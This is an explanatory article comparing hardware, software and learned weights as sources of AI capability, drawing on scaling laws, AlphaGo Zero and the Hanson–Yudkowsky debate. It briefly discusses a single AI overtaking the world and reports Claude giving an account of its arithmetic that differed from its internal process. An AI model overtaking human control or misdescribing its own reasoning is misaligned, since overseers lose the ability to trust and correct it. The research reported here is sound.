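# Hardware, software and learned parameters as sources of AI capability

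## What hardware, software and learned parameters are

A modern artificial intelligence (AI) system has three kinds of component. Hardware is the chips, memory and networks that do the arithmetic. Software is the code for the model's design, the procedure that trains it and the programs around it. People write this code, and increasingly AI systems do too. Learned parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that training sets automatically. In its glossary entry *What are Weights?*, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI equates the weights with the model's "knowledge".

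Researchers disagree about which component explains what AI systems can do. Some point to the growth of computing power, others to better algorithms, and others to the large amount of detail that models learn from human writing. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because "software" and "source" each have more than one meaning here.

### One small model from start to finish

In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, published *microgpt*, a complete language model in 200 lines of Python. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. This one learns from a file of 32,033 first names. The code splits each name into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. The 27 possible tokens are the letters a to z and one marker for the start and end of a name.

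The code then lays out a network with 4,192 weights. 432 of them represent the tokens as lists of sixteen numbers, 256 represent positions in the name, 3,072 mix and transform those lists, and the last 432 turn the result into a score for each possible next token. This layout is the model's architecture, a small version of the transformer design behind today's large language models. Every weight starts as a small random number, so the network's output is noise at first.

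Training repeats one cycle. The program takes a name, say "emma", and at each position the network assigns a probability to each of the 27 tokens. The program then computes the loss, which is the average over the name of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero for a perfect prediction and large for a confident mistake. Next the program works backwards through the calculation to find whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and it moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After 1,000 names, which took about a minute on Karpathy's laptop, the loss had fallen from 3.3 to about 2.37, meaning that the typical probability given to the right token had risen from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11.

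Karpathy then froze the weights and used the model to generate names, including "kamon", "karai" and "vialan". Nothing in the 200 lines of code is about names, so running the same code on a file of city names or short poems would train a model to generate those instead.

Chips supply compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per training token, which puts microgpt's whole training near 200 million FLOP. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, estimated that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is more than 10¹⁷ times as much. Karpathy writes that his file holds the full algorithm and that everything else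 "is just efficiency", but the largest training runs can finish in months only because of that efficiency, and without it they would never finish in practice.

Training produces a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that other chips can also run. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its flagship model for anyone to download. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and a few lines of code load them. Running them is harder because the file is far too large for a home graphics card. The technology reporter 问舟 (Wen Zhou, 2026) pointed out that it takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and 1.4 terabytes even at four bits.

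A commercial assistant needs several more steps than microgpt:

- **Pretraining** is the cycle above on trillions of tokens of text and other data. The pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. At this point the model only continues documents.
- **Fine-tuning** keeps the same algorithm and swaps the documents for curated conversations.
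- **Reinforcement learning (RL)** has the model produce its own attempts. People, another model or an automatic check score them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by applying RL in hundreds of domains to its predecessor, K3, and also replaced some of K3's layers.
- **Distillation** trains one model on the outputs of another. Ability passes across, though nobody copies any weights.
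- **A scaffold** is code around a finished model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. It leaves the weights as they were.

### Two levels of procedure

People wrote microgpt's training program, but no one wrote the procedure in its weights that turns "kar" into "karai". *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses "base optimizer" for the process that searches for a model that performs well, and "learned algorithm" for what that search finds. Once training ends, the learned algorithm, rather than the base optimizer, acts on inputs.

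Learned parameters can carry out a calculation by a method that no programmer wrote. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal activity of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while a parallel path worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but had to find its own way of doing them.

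Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, has learned a fairly general procedure for addition. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues (2026) gave it questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model uses the same procedure for months and weekdays. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts the result to a month. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the mechanism in terms of circles, which work like dials. Each number has a position on several dials, and adding turns them. On a dial with five positions, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but a dial with twenty positions distinguishes them.

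The procedure is clever but unreliable. Llama got 97.2% of plain sums right but only 65.3% of the month questions, which a one-line program would answer perfectly.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observed in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a network for recognising objects takes under 100 lines of code, which students can learn to follow, but that nobody understands its millions of trained weights. A person could inspect every weight and still not be able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Researchers can now explain how models perform some particular skills, though still not most of what a large model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for instance, identifies single neurons in Llama that track the last digit of a sum or whether the sum is odd or even.

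### Is the learned part software?

Both levels are called "software", and there is a case for this. In 2017 Karpathy called neural networks "Software 2.0", a kind of program written in weights. Boykis (2017), in *Data ex machina*, summarised the idea as people specifying the behaviour they want, often through examples, and letting computers search for a program that fits, instead of writing instructions. Karpathy likened the dataset and the architecture to source code, and training to the compiler that turns that code into a working program (quoted in Willison, 2022).

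David Manheim's essay *AI is not software* argues that people create and run AI with software, but that the result is a different type of thing. One reader replied that running a model is literally executing code, and that software has always included data as well as instructions. Another thought that AI is software "in something like the same way a human being is chemistry", and that calling it software is true but does little to explain what it does.

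Manheim took up that comparison in a second essay, *Technologies and Terminology*, written with help from the AI researcher Abram Demski. Demski argued that a hardware enthusiast could just as well have dismissed the word "software", since a program is only a state of the machine. The enthusiast would have been right about the physics but would have failed to foresee that programming would become a profession. Manheim proposed "deepware" for the learned part. In a related online discussion, readers preferred "ML-ware", for machine learning, to "fuzzware" and "hunchware", partly because it covers all kinds of learned systems and excludes hand-written algorithms. None of these words has caught on. Using "software" for written code and "weights" for the trained numbers makes the same distinction, and the practical differences between them are large enough to justify it.

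| | Hardware | Software | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Chip designers and factories | Programmers and AI systems | The training program, working on data |
| Size | Thousands of chips for a large training run | 200 lines for the essentials, far more in production | 4,192 numbers in microgpt, 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Cost | Manufacture and electricity, for every unit | Design work and test runs | One training run; for a leading model, hundreds of millions of dollars in all |
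| Copying | Needs a factory | Almost free | Almost free, though running the copy takes hardware |
| Readability | Engineers have the full design | Line by line | A few procedures decoded, most opaque |
| Changing it | Buy or build new machines | Edit a line | Train further; there is no line to edit |

### Training data and sizes in bits

Training data has no column in the table because it is an input. Karpathy could delete the file of names after training and the model would still produce names. Only the data's trace in the weights remains, and Lillicrap and Kording argue that this trace makes up most of a trained network. Their example is an adult's knowledge that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No compact rule generates such facts, so they have to come from the world.

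Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model's weights can store in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so any success had to come from memory. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. With ordinary text, models memorised until they were full, then began to generalise and retained less about individual items. Storage also depends on repetition. In an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, reviewed in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), models stored 2 bits per weight when they saw each invented fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when they saw it 100 times.

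Issa Rice proposed using bits to compare the learned part with the written part. Rice wanted to make sense of a dispute, in which the economist Robin Hanson figures prominently, over whether the power of a mind lies in its "architecture" or its "content". The size of the source code would measure architecture, and the size of the trained model would measure content. Rice searched the paper on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, for half an hour without finding either figure, but rough numbers are easy to work out today. Two hundred lines of code with about 40 characters each take up about 8 kilobytes, or 64,000 bits. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, which is 250 million times as much. The human genome, which some writers treat as the counterpart of source code, is in between, at no more than 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

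One of the two objections in the replies to Rice was that weights compress well. Engineers often shrink a trained network tenfold, and sometimes a hundredfold if they accept some loss of accuracy. The capacity measurements fit this. At 3.6 bits per weight, a 2-terabyte file has room for about 450 gigabytes of memorised material, assuming that the 3.6-bit figure, measured on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, also holds for a model with a trillion. The reply that raised this objection also noted that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to get the small network was to train the large one first.

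The other objection was that the size of the weights does not indicate how much effort programmers put in. Changing a network from 10 layers to 100 takes one extra character of code and multiplies the number of weights in those layers by ten. The size of the code is also an unreliable measure, because a short program may rely on large libraries for much of what it does.

Size in bits is also a limited measure because microgpt's file of weights is exactly as long before training as after it, even though training takes the model from producing noise to producing names. Anyone who has the code, the names and the starting random numbers can rebuild the trained weights by running the program again, so strictly speaking the weights contain no additional information. Anyone given the trained weights can skip that computation, which takes a minute for microgpt and months on thousands of chips for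 a leading model, but a count in bits leaves this out. The gap between 8 kilobytes and 2 terabytes does show that very little of a large model's detail can have come from its programmers, but it does not measure how much the programmers' part mattered.

### Three meanings of "source"

Asking for the source of a capability can mean asking which part of the finished system contains it. Microgpt's ability to generate names is in its weights. Resetting them to random numbers removes the ability, even though the code and the laptop are unchanged. But the weights provide this ability only when the code uses them in the right way. The same 4,192 numbers would produce gibberish in a network with a different layout. Some abilities of a complete system are in the software instead, such as long multiplication when a scaffold passes it to a calculator.

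We can also ask what caused the ability. For microgpt, the causes include the names, the training procedure and the minute of computing, and if any one of them were missing, the model would produce noise. Since each was necessary, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the result each contributed.

Credit for a capability can be divided into percentages when the question is about a difference between two systems or between one year and another, because the answer then depends on what varied. If Karpathy trains one copy on first names and another on cities, the data explains the whole difference in what they write, although both needed the code and chips just as much. If he trains one copy for ten times as many steps on the same file, the difference comes mostly from compute. Chips, code and data have all changed together between one year's leading models and the next, so separating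 their effects takes either experiments that hold some of them fixed or statistical estimates from the historical record.

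## The case that computing power is the main source

Learning programs are nearly as old as computers. In 1958 IBM had a checkers program by Arthur Samuel that learned how to score positions. It beat a Connecticut checkers champion, as the roboticist Hans Moravec recounts in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). People who see compute as the main source of AI capability argue from this history that general learning methods existed for decades but achieved little because computers were too slow. They say these methods became capable once they had enough compute. They don't count learned weights as a rival explanation, because training produces the weights by using compute to process data.

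One objection is that the same chips can run both weak and strong models. Karpathy's laptop ran microgpt just as well before training, when the model produced noise, as it did afterwards. Defenders of compute reply that this counts only the computing used to run the model, not the computing used to train it. Training compute explains why a trained model beats an untrained one, but not why two models trained with about the same compute can differ in capability, as two models from Google's DeepMind did in 2022.

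### Moravec's comparison with the brain

Moravec first made the argument as a student at Stanford, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He estimated that human vision applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as finding edges, to a million-pixel image every second. Stanford's PDP-10 computer needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He blamed this gap for AI's disappointing progress. He compared the field to aviation, writing that "with enough power anything will fly," while inventors with weak engines had struggled over fine points of design.

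Hans Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) thought that the ideas of the day might fail even with a billion times more computing power. He also proposed that if researchers already had methods that worked and lacked only speed, they could test one by running it slowly. By Moravec's figures, fully processing one image should take 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

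This is a fair test of a finished program, but nobody had a finished program at the time. Finding a good program takes many trials, and Moravec had argued that more computing power would let researchers compare rival methods by experiment. Learning from examples also takes many trials, and at two days per image, a million images would take about 5,000 years.

In 1998 Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, to estimate how much computing the whole brain does. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

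He also blamed the slow decades on a lack of computing power. From 1960 to 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers, short of money, bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and their machines stayed at about a million instructions per second. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines to chess projects, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The success in chess fits his explanation, though the game's exact rules and the talented programmers it attracted may also have helped.

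Moravec gives the example of programs that read printed text. When common computers ran at 10 million instructions per second, these programs relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Once computers exceeded 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The extra computing power had made it practical to replace hand-written rules with learned parameters.

The brain estimate is uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his figure rose from 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. The estimate also covers only running a mind, not training one. A machine at 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 30,000 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Moravec did expect factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times faster, but those would still need about 30 years. His date was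 about right, although training took far more compute than he had allowed for. His view would have looked wrong if machines had passed his figure by a wide margin and still could not read, talk or see.

### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turned the argument into advice about which methods to choose. He described the same sequence of events in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Simpler methods that could use far more computation eventually beat those systems. In speech recognition, for instance, early systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that had less built-in knowledge and used more computation.

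Sutton's explanation is that the available compute hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to make progress. Over a longer period, compute becomes vastly cheaper, and the methods that gain most from this are search, which tries many possibilities, and learning.

Samuel Albanie, a computer vision researcher, spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks, but in early 2021 a simple system with far more pretraining compute outperformed his approach. A blogger who quotes his account in *The compute theory of everything* (2026) objects that compute is necessary but not sufficient.

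If hand-built knowledge kept its lead in some field while compute grew a thousandfold, that would count against Sutton's claim. But the claim is about the long run, so a defender can always say that not enough time has passed. The essay also supports the compute view less than people often suppose, because Sutton ranks methods by how well they use compute, and somebody has to invent those methods. He says that modern vision networks still have convolution built in. Human insight produced this design, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

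### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with much the same design as GPT-2 but 117 times as many weights (175 billion). It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2020) took this as evidence for the strong claim that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Branwen attributed a weaker version to DeepMind, in which researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one and compute mainly helps them search.

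Branwen argues that predicting text leads to intelligence because the easy gains run out. A model first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words go together. After that, its remaining errors concern matters such as whether a character is still alive or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. These errors hardly affect the average loss. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", rather than guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. So a small fall in loss late in training can reflect a large gain in understanding.

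Branwen had long found this argument hard to refute but unconvincing, because the necessary text might not exist, or models might go on absorbing facts without learning to reason. The hypothesis would fail if loss stopped falling as models grew, or if it kept falling and no new abilities appeared. Neither happened with GPT-3. But as far as Branwen knew, nobody had predicted in numbers which abilities would appear at which model size, so the hypothesis was much more useful for predicting loss than abilities.

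The strong version of this case now needs a qualification. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, although more pretraining compute still helps.

### What ten times more compute buys

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate loss to the resources used. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, made them famous. The standard form comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted this equation:

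*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

- *L* is the pretraining loss, the average of −ln *p* per token.
- *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A*/*N*ᵅ is the penalty for a limited model. *A* sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
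- *B*/*D*ᵝ is the matching penalty for limited data.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so compute is *C* ≈ 6*ND*. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the constants to *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, α = 0.348, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The table applies them to Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models with similar compute budgets, and to a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, with the increase split evenly between more weights and more data.

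| | Weights | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |

Ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.053, which is a third of the loss that training can remove. This raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%. These small gains multiply over a long text, so a passage of 1,000 tokens becomes about 10²³ times as probable. Still, returns diminish quickly, and halving the removable loss would take about fifty times more compute.

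Gopher and Chinchilla show the limits of the compute view. DeepMind used about the same compute to train both, but gave Chinchilla a quarter of the weights and over four times the data. According to the formula, this better split was worth about half as much as the tenfold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests, and by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam. The constants in the formula also depend on the architecture, training procedure and data quality. A scaling law therefore measures the effect of compute while these stay fixed, and cannot show that they matter less than compute.

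### How the laws have held up

The 2020 law was wrong about how to divide compute between model size and data. Under it, a tenfold increase in compute was best used to make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Developers followed it, and GPT-3, Gopher and several other models had hundreds of billions of weights but only about 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the error to the 2020 team's use of one training schedule for every run. This made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was, and contributed to the conclusion that models should grow faster than their datasets. They recommended increasing weights and data in equal proportion.

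Besiroglu and colleagues later found an error in the constants of DeepMind's equation. They recovered the data from the colours of dots in a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per weight, while the corrected ones gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that some reported model sizes were off by as much as 15%, depending on how one counts weights, but that the ratio was still about 20.

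Long-range predictions have been less accurate. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the equation to DeepMind's smaller runs and found that its predictions became noticeably worse on runs with up to 50 times more compute. Their own, more detailed formula did better in separate tests on models of up to two billion weights, even with a thousandfold gap in compute. The pattern of steady, diminishing returns is well established, but the exact constants are not safe to extrapolate very far.

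AI companies still rely on loss. In late 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published their pretraining loss over time, and both fell. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

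### Three ways hardware helps

Scaling laws describe the use of hardware for bigger training runs, but hardware also allows more computation per answer. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second and looked ahead fourteen half-moves on average. Language models can likewise generate intermediate steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science. The same weights can therefore give weak or strong answers depending on how much computing they get. The extra steps help only if the model can use them, and microgpt would produce only names however long it ran.

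The remaining use of computing power is research. DeepMind needed its 400 training runs to discover that developers were making models too large, and anyone can now apply that lesson without repeating the runs. Some of what looks like progress in software therefore began as experiments on expensive hardware. Chips also affect which algorithms look promising, an effect researchers call the hardware lottery. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how companies allocate their compute as one of three measures of how fast AI is developing.

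This argument can be taken too far. If compute gets the credit for every idea that somebody tested on a computer, no discovery could count against the compute view. A fairer version is that compute limits how fast researchers can find good algorithms. This claim would be wrong if groups with little compute found improvements just as often as groups with a lot.

### Better chips or bigger budgets

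Another objection is that much of the growth in training compute came from spending. Branwen estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million and used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 probably used over 300 times as much compute, and a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, at least 40 times as much as GPT-3. On these rough figures, a dollar bought less than ten times as much computing in 2025 as in 2020, and larger budgets account for most of the growth.

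Defenders can accept this, because their claim is about the amount of compute, not who paid for it. Moravec thought in the 1970s that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach his target in about ten years. Branwen likewise argued in 2020 that the hardware for much larger models already existed, but that no organisation was willing to pay for it.

The effect of spending also depended on the previous thirty years of improvements in chips. In 1990, according to Moravec, a computer that ran a million instructions per second cost $1,000. Even if each instruction performed one of the operations needed, training GPT-3 in a year would have taken ten billion of these machines and cost $10 trillion, which no budget could have covered.

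The objection weakens Sutton's argument more than Branwen's, because Sutton's relies on computation becoming steadily cheaper. A company that starts at $5 million can raise its spending fortyfold in a few years, but doing the same from several hundred million would mean spending over $10 billion on a single model.

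## The case that algorithms are the main source

Sutton's argument leaves open where good methods come from. On the algorithmic view, capability comes mainly from a good learning procedure. Once people have one, knowledge follows easily, because the procedure can extract it from data or produce it through practice. Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that the procedure is more useful than the trained network, because the network is of little use outside the task it already performs, whereas someone who knows how to train it can build networks for other tasks. This is less true of today's language models, which handle many tasks with one set of weights.

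### Yudkowsky's deep insights

In late 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued online about whether a single AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson thought that a powerful mind needs a huge stock of separate knowledge and skills, which no small team could supply quickly.

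Yudkowsky thought AI needs a few good ideas. He wrote, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *Architecture*, that intelligence is "mostly about architecture", and that architecture is "mostly about deep insights". His example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Suppose a net links both flu and smoking to coughing. A cough makes flu more likely, and learning that the patient smokes then makes flu less likely, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case. The same mathematics can be used to diagnose faults in an engine.

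He also compared humans with chimpanzees. He thought humans had a better mental architecture, and that this made an enormous difference. Hanson attributed the difference to a one-time gain, the ability to accumulate culture.

The small size of the human genome supports Yudkowsky's side. The genome holds at most 750 megabytes, and Lillicrap and Kording add that most of its roughly 20,000 genes probably carry no information specific to the brain. So the genome cannot contain an adult's knowledge, and people with the same inherited design can learn farming or physics. But that design could still consist of thousands of separate tricks rather than a few insights, because even 1% of 750 megabytes would make a program of nearly 190,000 lines at 40 characters a line.

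Both sides could agree that an adult mind contains a vast amount of detail, but they disagreed about how hard that detail is to acquire. Hanson's view requires that there be "no master trick to learning or producing content" (quoted in Issawiki).

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had learned from expert games and used one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, started with random weights, and was given only the rules.

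The program improved by playing against itself. In each position, it searched possible continuations, using the network's predictions to choose which to explore. This search usually found better moves than the network's first prediction. After each game, training adjusted the weights to bring the network's move predictions closer to the moves the search had selected, and its forecasts of the result closer to the actual result. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

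AlphaGo Zero was superhuman after three days of training. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side of the debate. People had built up opening patterns and tactics over centuries, and DeepMind improved the program by discarding them all. The design also became simpler as the play became stronger. Within about two years, Go programs went from losing to professionals to far surpassing them.

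Lillicrap and Kording contrast Go with tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, so AlphaGo Zero's weights must hold a great deal of detail, but the program produced that detail itself.

One objection is that Go comes with a perfect simulator. The rules determine the result of every move and who has won, and a computer can quickly apply them millions of times. A doctor cannot test a treatment that way. Yudkowsky replied that human players had the same rules and still needed centuries to develop their skill. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Go was easy, but it does not show that the same method works where practice is slow or expensive.

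Later programs give a better answer, because they learn their own simulators. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) describes EfficientZero V2, which builds a model of an Atari video game as it plays and plans inside that model. It had the equivalent of two hours' play per game. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester, its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29, although it did badly at some games with rare rewards. Dreamer 4 learned a model of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised entirely inside that model. It then managed to collect diamonds in the real game, which takes thousands of decisions in a row. Atari games and Minecraft are still simple compared with medicine or business.

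Compute is the harder objection, because AlphaGo Zero's algorithm replaced human knowledge of Go but still needed a lot of computing power. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs, Google's AI chips, but those ran the finished program, and generating the practice games took far more hardware. Its successor, AlphaZero, trained on about 40 million games, more than 200 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years. A learned simulator would not remove the need for compute, since simulating games also takes compute. Yudkowsky allowed that rivals might be unable to copy AlphaGo Zero for lack of TPUs. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay discussed below, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more compute.

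### How attention changed language models

Language models provide a case in which a new algorithm got more out of the same chips and data. Until about 2017 many of the best ones used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed number of memory cells. At each token it updates every cell:

*c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*g*ₜ

- *c*ₜ₋₁ and *c*ₜ are the contents of the cell before and after token *t*.
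- *g*ₜ is the new information.
- *f*ₜ and *i*ₜ are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old content to keep and how much of the new to add. The network computes them from the current token and its own previous output.

Information about a name on the first page therefore has to persist through an update at every later token. If *f*ₜ is 0.99 each time, 0.7% of the original signal is left after 500 tokens. The network also has to finish token 499 before it can start token 500, so a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once is idle much of the time.

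The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps a record of every earlier token instead of a running summary. For each token, it uses learned weights to compute three lists of numbers. The query represents what information would be useful at this point, the key represents what kind of information the token has, and the value is the information itself. In an operation called attention, the model scores how well the current query matches each available key, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and blends the values in those proportions.

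Suppose a story mentions Maria, a porter and a suitcase, and the model must continue "the keys belonged to". If the attention scores for the three are 4, 1 and 0, their shares of attention are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so nearly all the information comes from "Maria". Attention reaches the name in one step whether it is five tokens back or 5,000.

During training the whole text is available, so an attention layer can process all its tokens together. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an LSTM layer needs 1,000 steps in a row, while an attention layer needs only a handful of large matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very fast. But the attention layer has to compare about 500,000 pairs of tokens, and doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that number.

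In a program like microgpt, attention takes a dozen or so lines. Kaplan and colleagues found in their 2020 work on scaling laws that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage about as well as transformers but fell behind on later ones, which fits with attention helping a model use earlier text. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the switch from LSTMs to transformers made a huge difference, which grows with scale. That growth also limits how much of the gain can be attributed to the algorithm alone, because attention would have helped much less on the computers of the 1990s.

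### Why most improvements are small

Few algorithmic inventions have mattered as much as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed important innovations dating from 2012 to 2023 from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold saving in compute, although an earlier estimate for the period was 22,000-fold. Byrnes concludes from their results that five well-known refinements, including better schedules for the size of training steps, together improved efficiency by less than 1.5 times. Mixture-of-experts, which runs only part of the network for each token, improved it by perhaps two or three times. Hanson argues in *How Different AGI Software* that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small gains.

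Improvements also often fail to transfer. Optimizers, the rules that turn errors into changes to the weights, are an example. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a long period when every other machine learning thesis seemed to propose an optimizer that beat the standard one, Adam, on some narrow test. More than ten years later, leading models still commonly use Adam, though a newer optimizer, Muon, does bring some real improvement.

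Defenders of algorithms can reply that tests on small models miss the most important changes. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, innovations whose benefit grows with compute account for most of the gains in efficiency. Small gains can also add up. The final training run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits several algorithmic changes, including mixture-of-experts and a more compact form of attention. The two models learned from different data, though, so this was not a controlled comparison.

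Byrnes takes the small gains as evidence for a different version of the algorithmic view. He thinks researchers quickly get close to the best a given method can do, so a large gain requires a new method. He would be wrong if refinements to the transformer kept adding up to thousandfold gains. AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence on this point, because big jumps may be more likely where few people are competing. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that Go, unlike AI today, was not a competitive industry.

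### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that a far more powerful method exists but nobody has found it yet. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Humans used this one design to invent science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to the tasks our ancestors faced on the savannah. Byrnes answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a method by arguing that simple ideas can take a long time to find. He notes that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes before Judea Pearl and others worked out an elegant framework.

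Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute that went into the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 used. His estimate depends on his view of what the brain computes, and nobody can test the estimate without the algorithm.

He argues that language models make up for the missing algorithm by imitating human text. This makes them capable quickly but limits them to roughly what humans already know. He contrasts them with deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a grammatical language without having one around them. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not do that. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he makes the same contrast with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human ideas about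 chess and Go in training runs of up to 72 hours.

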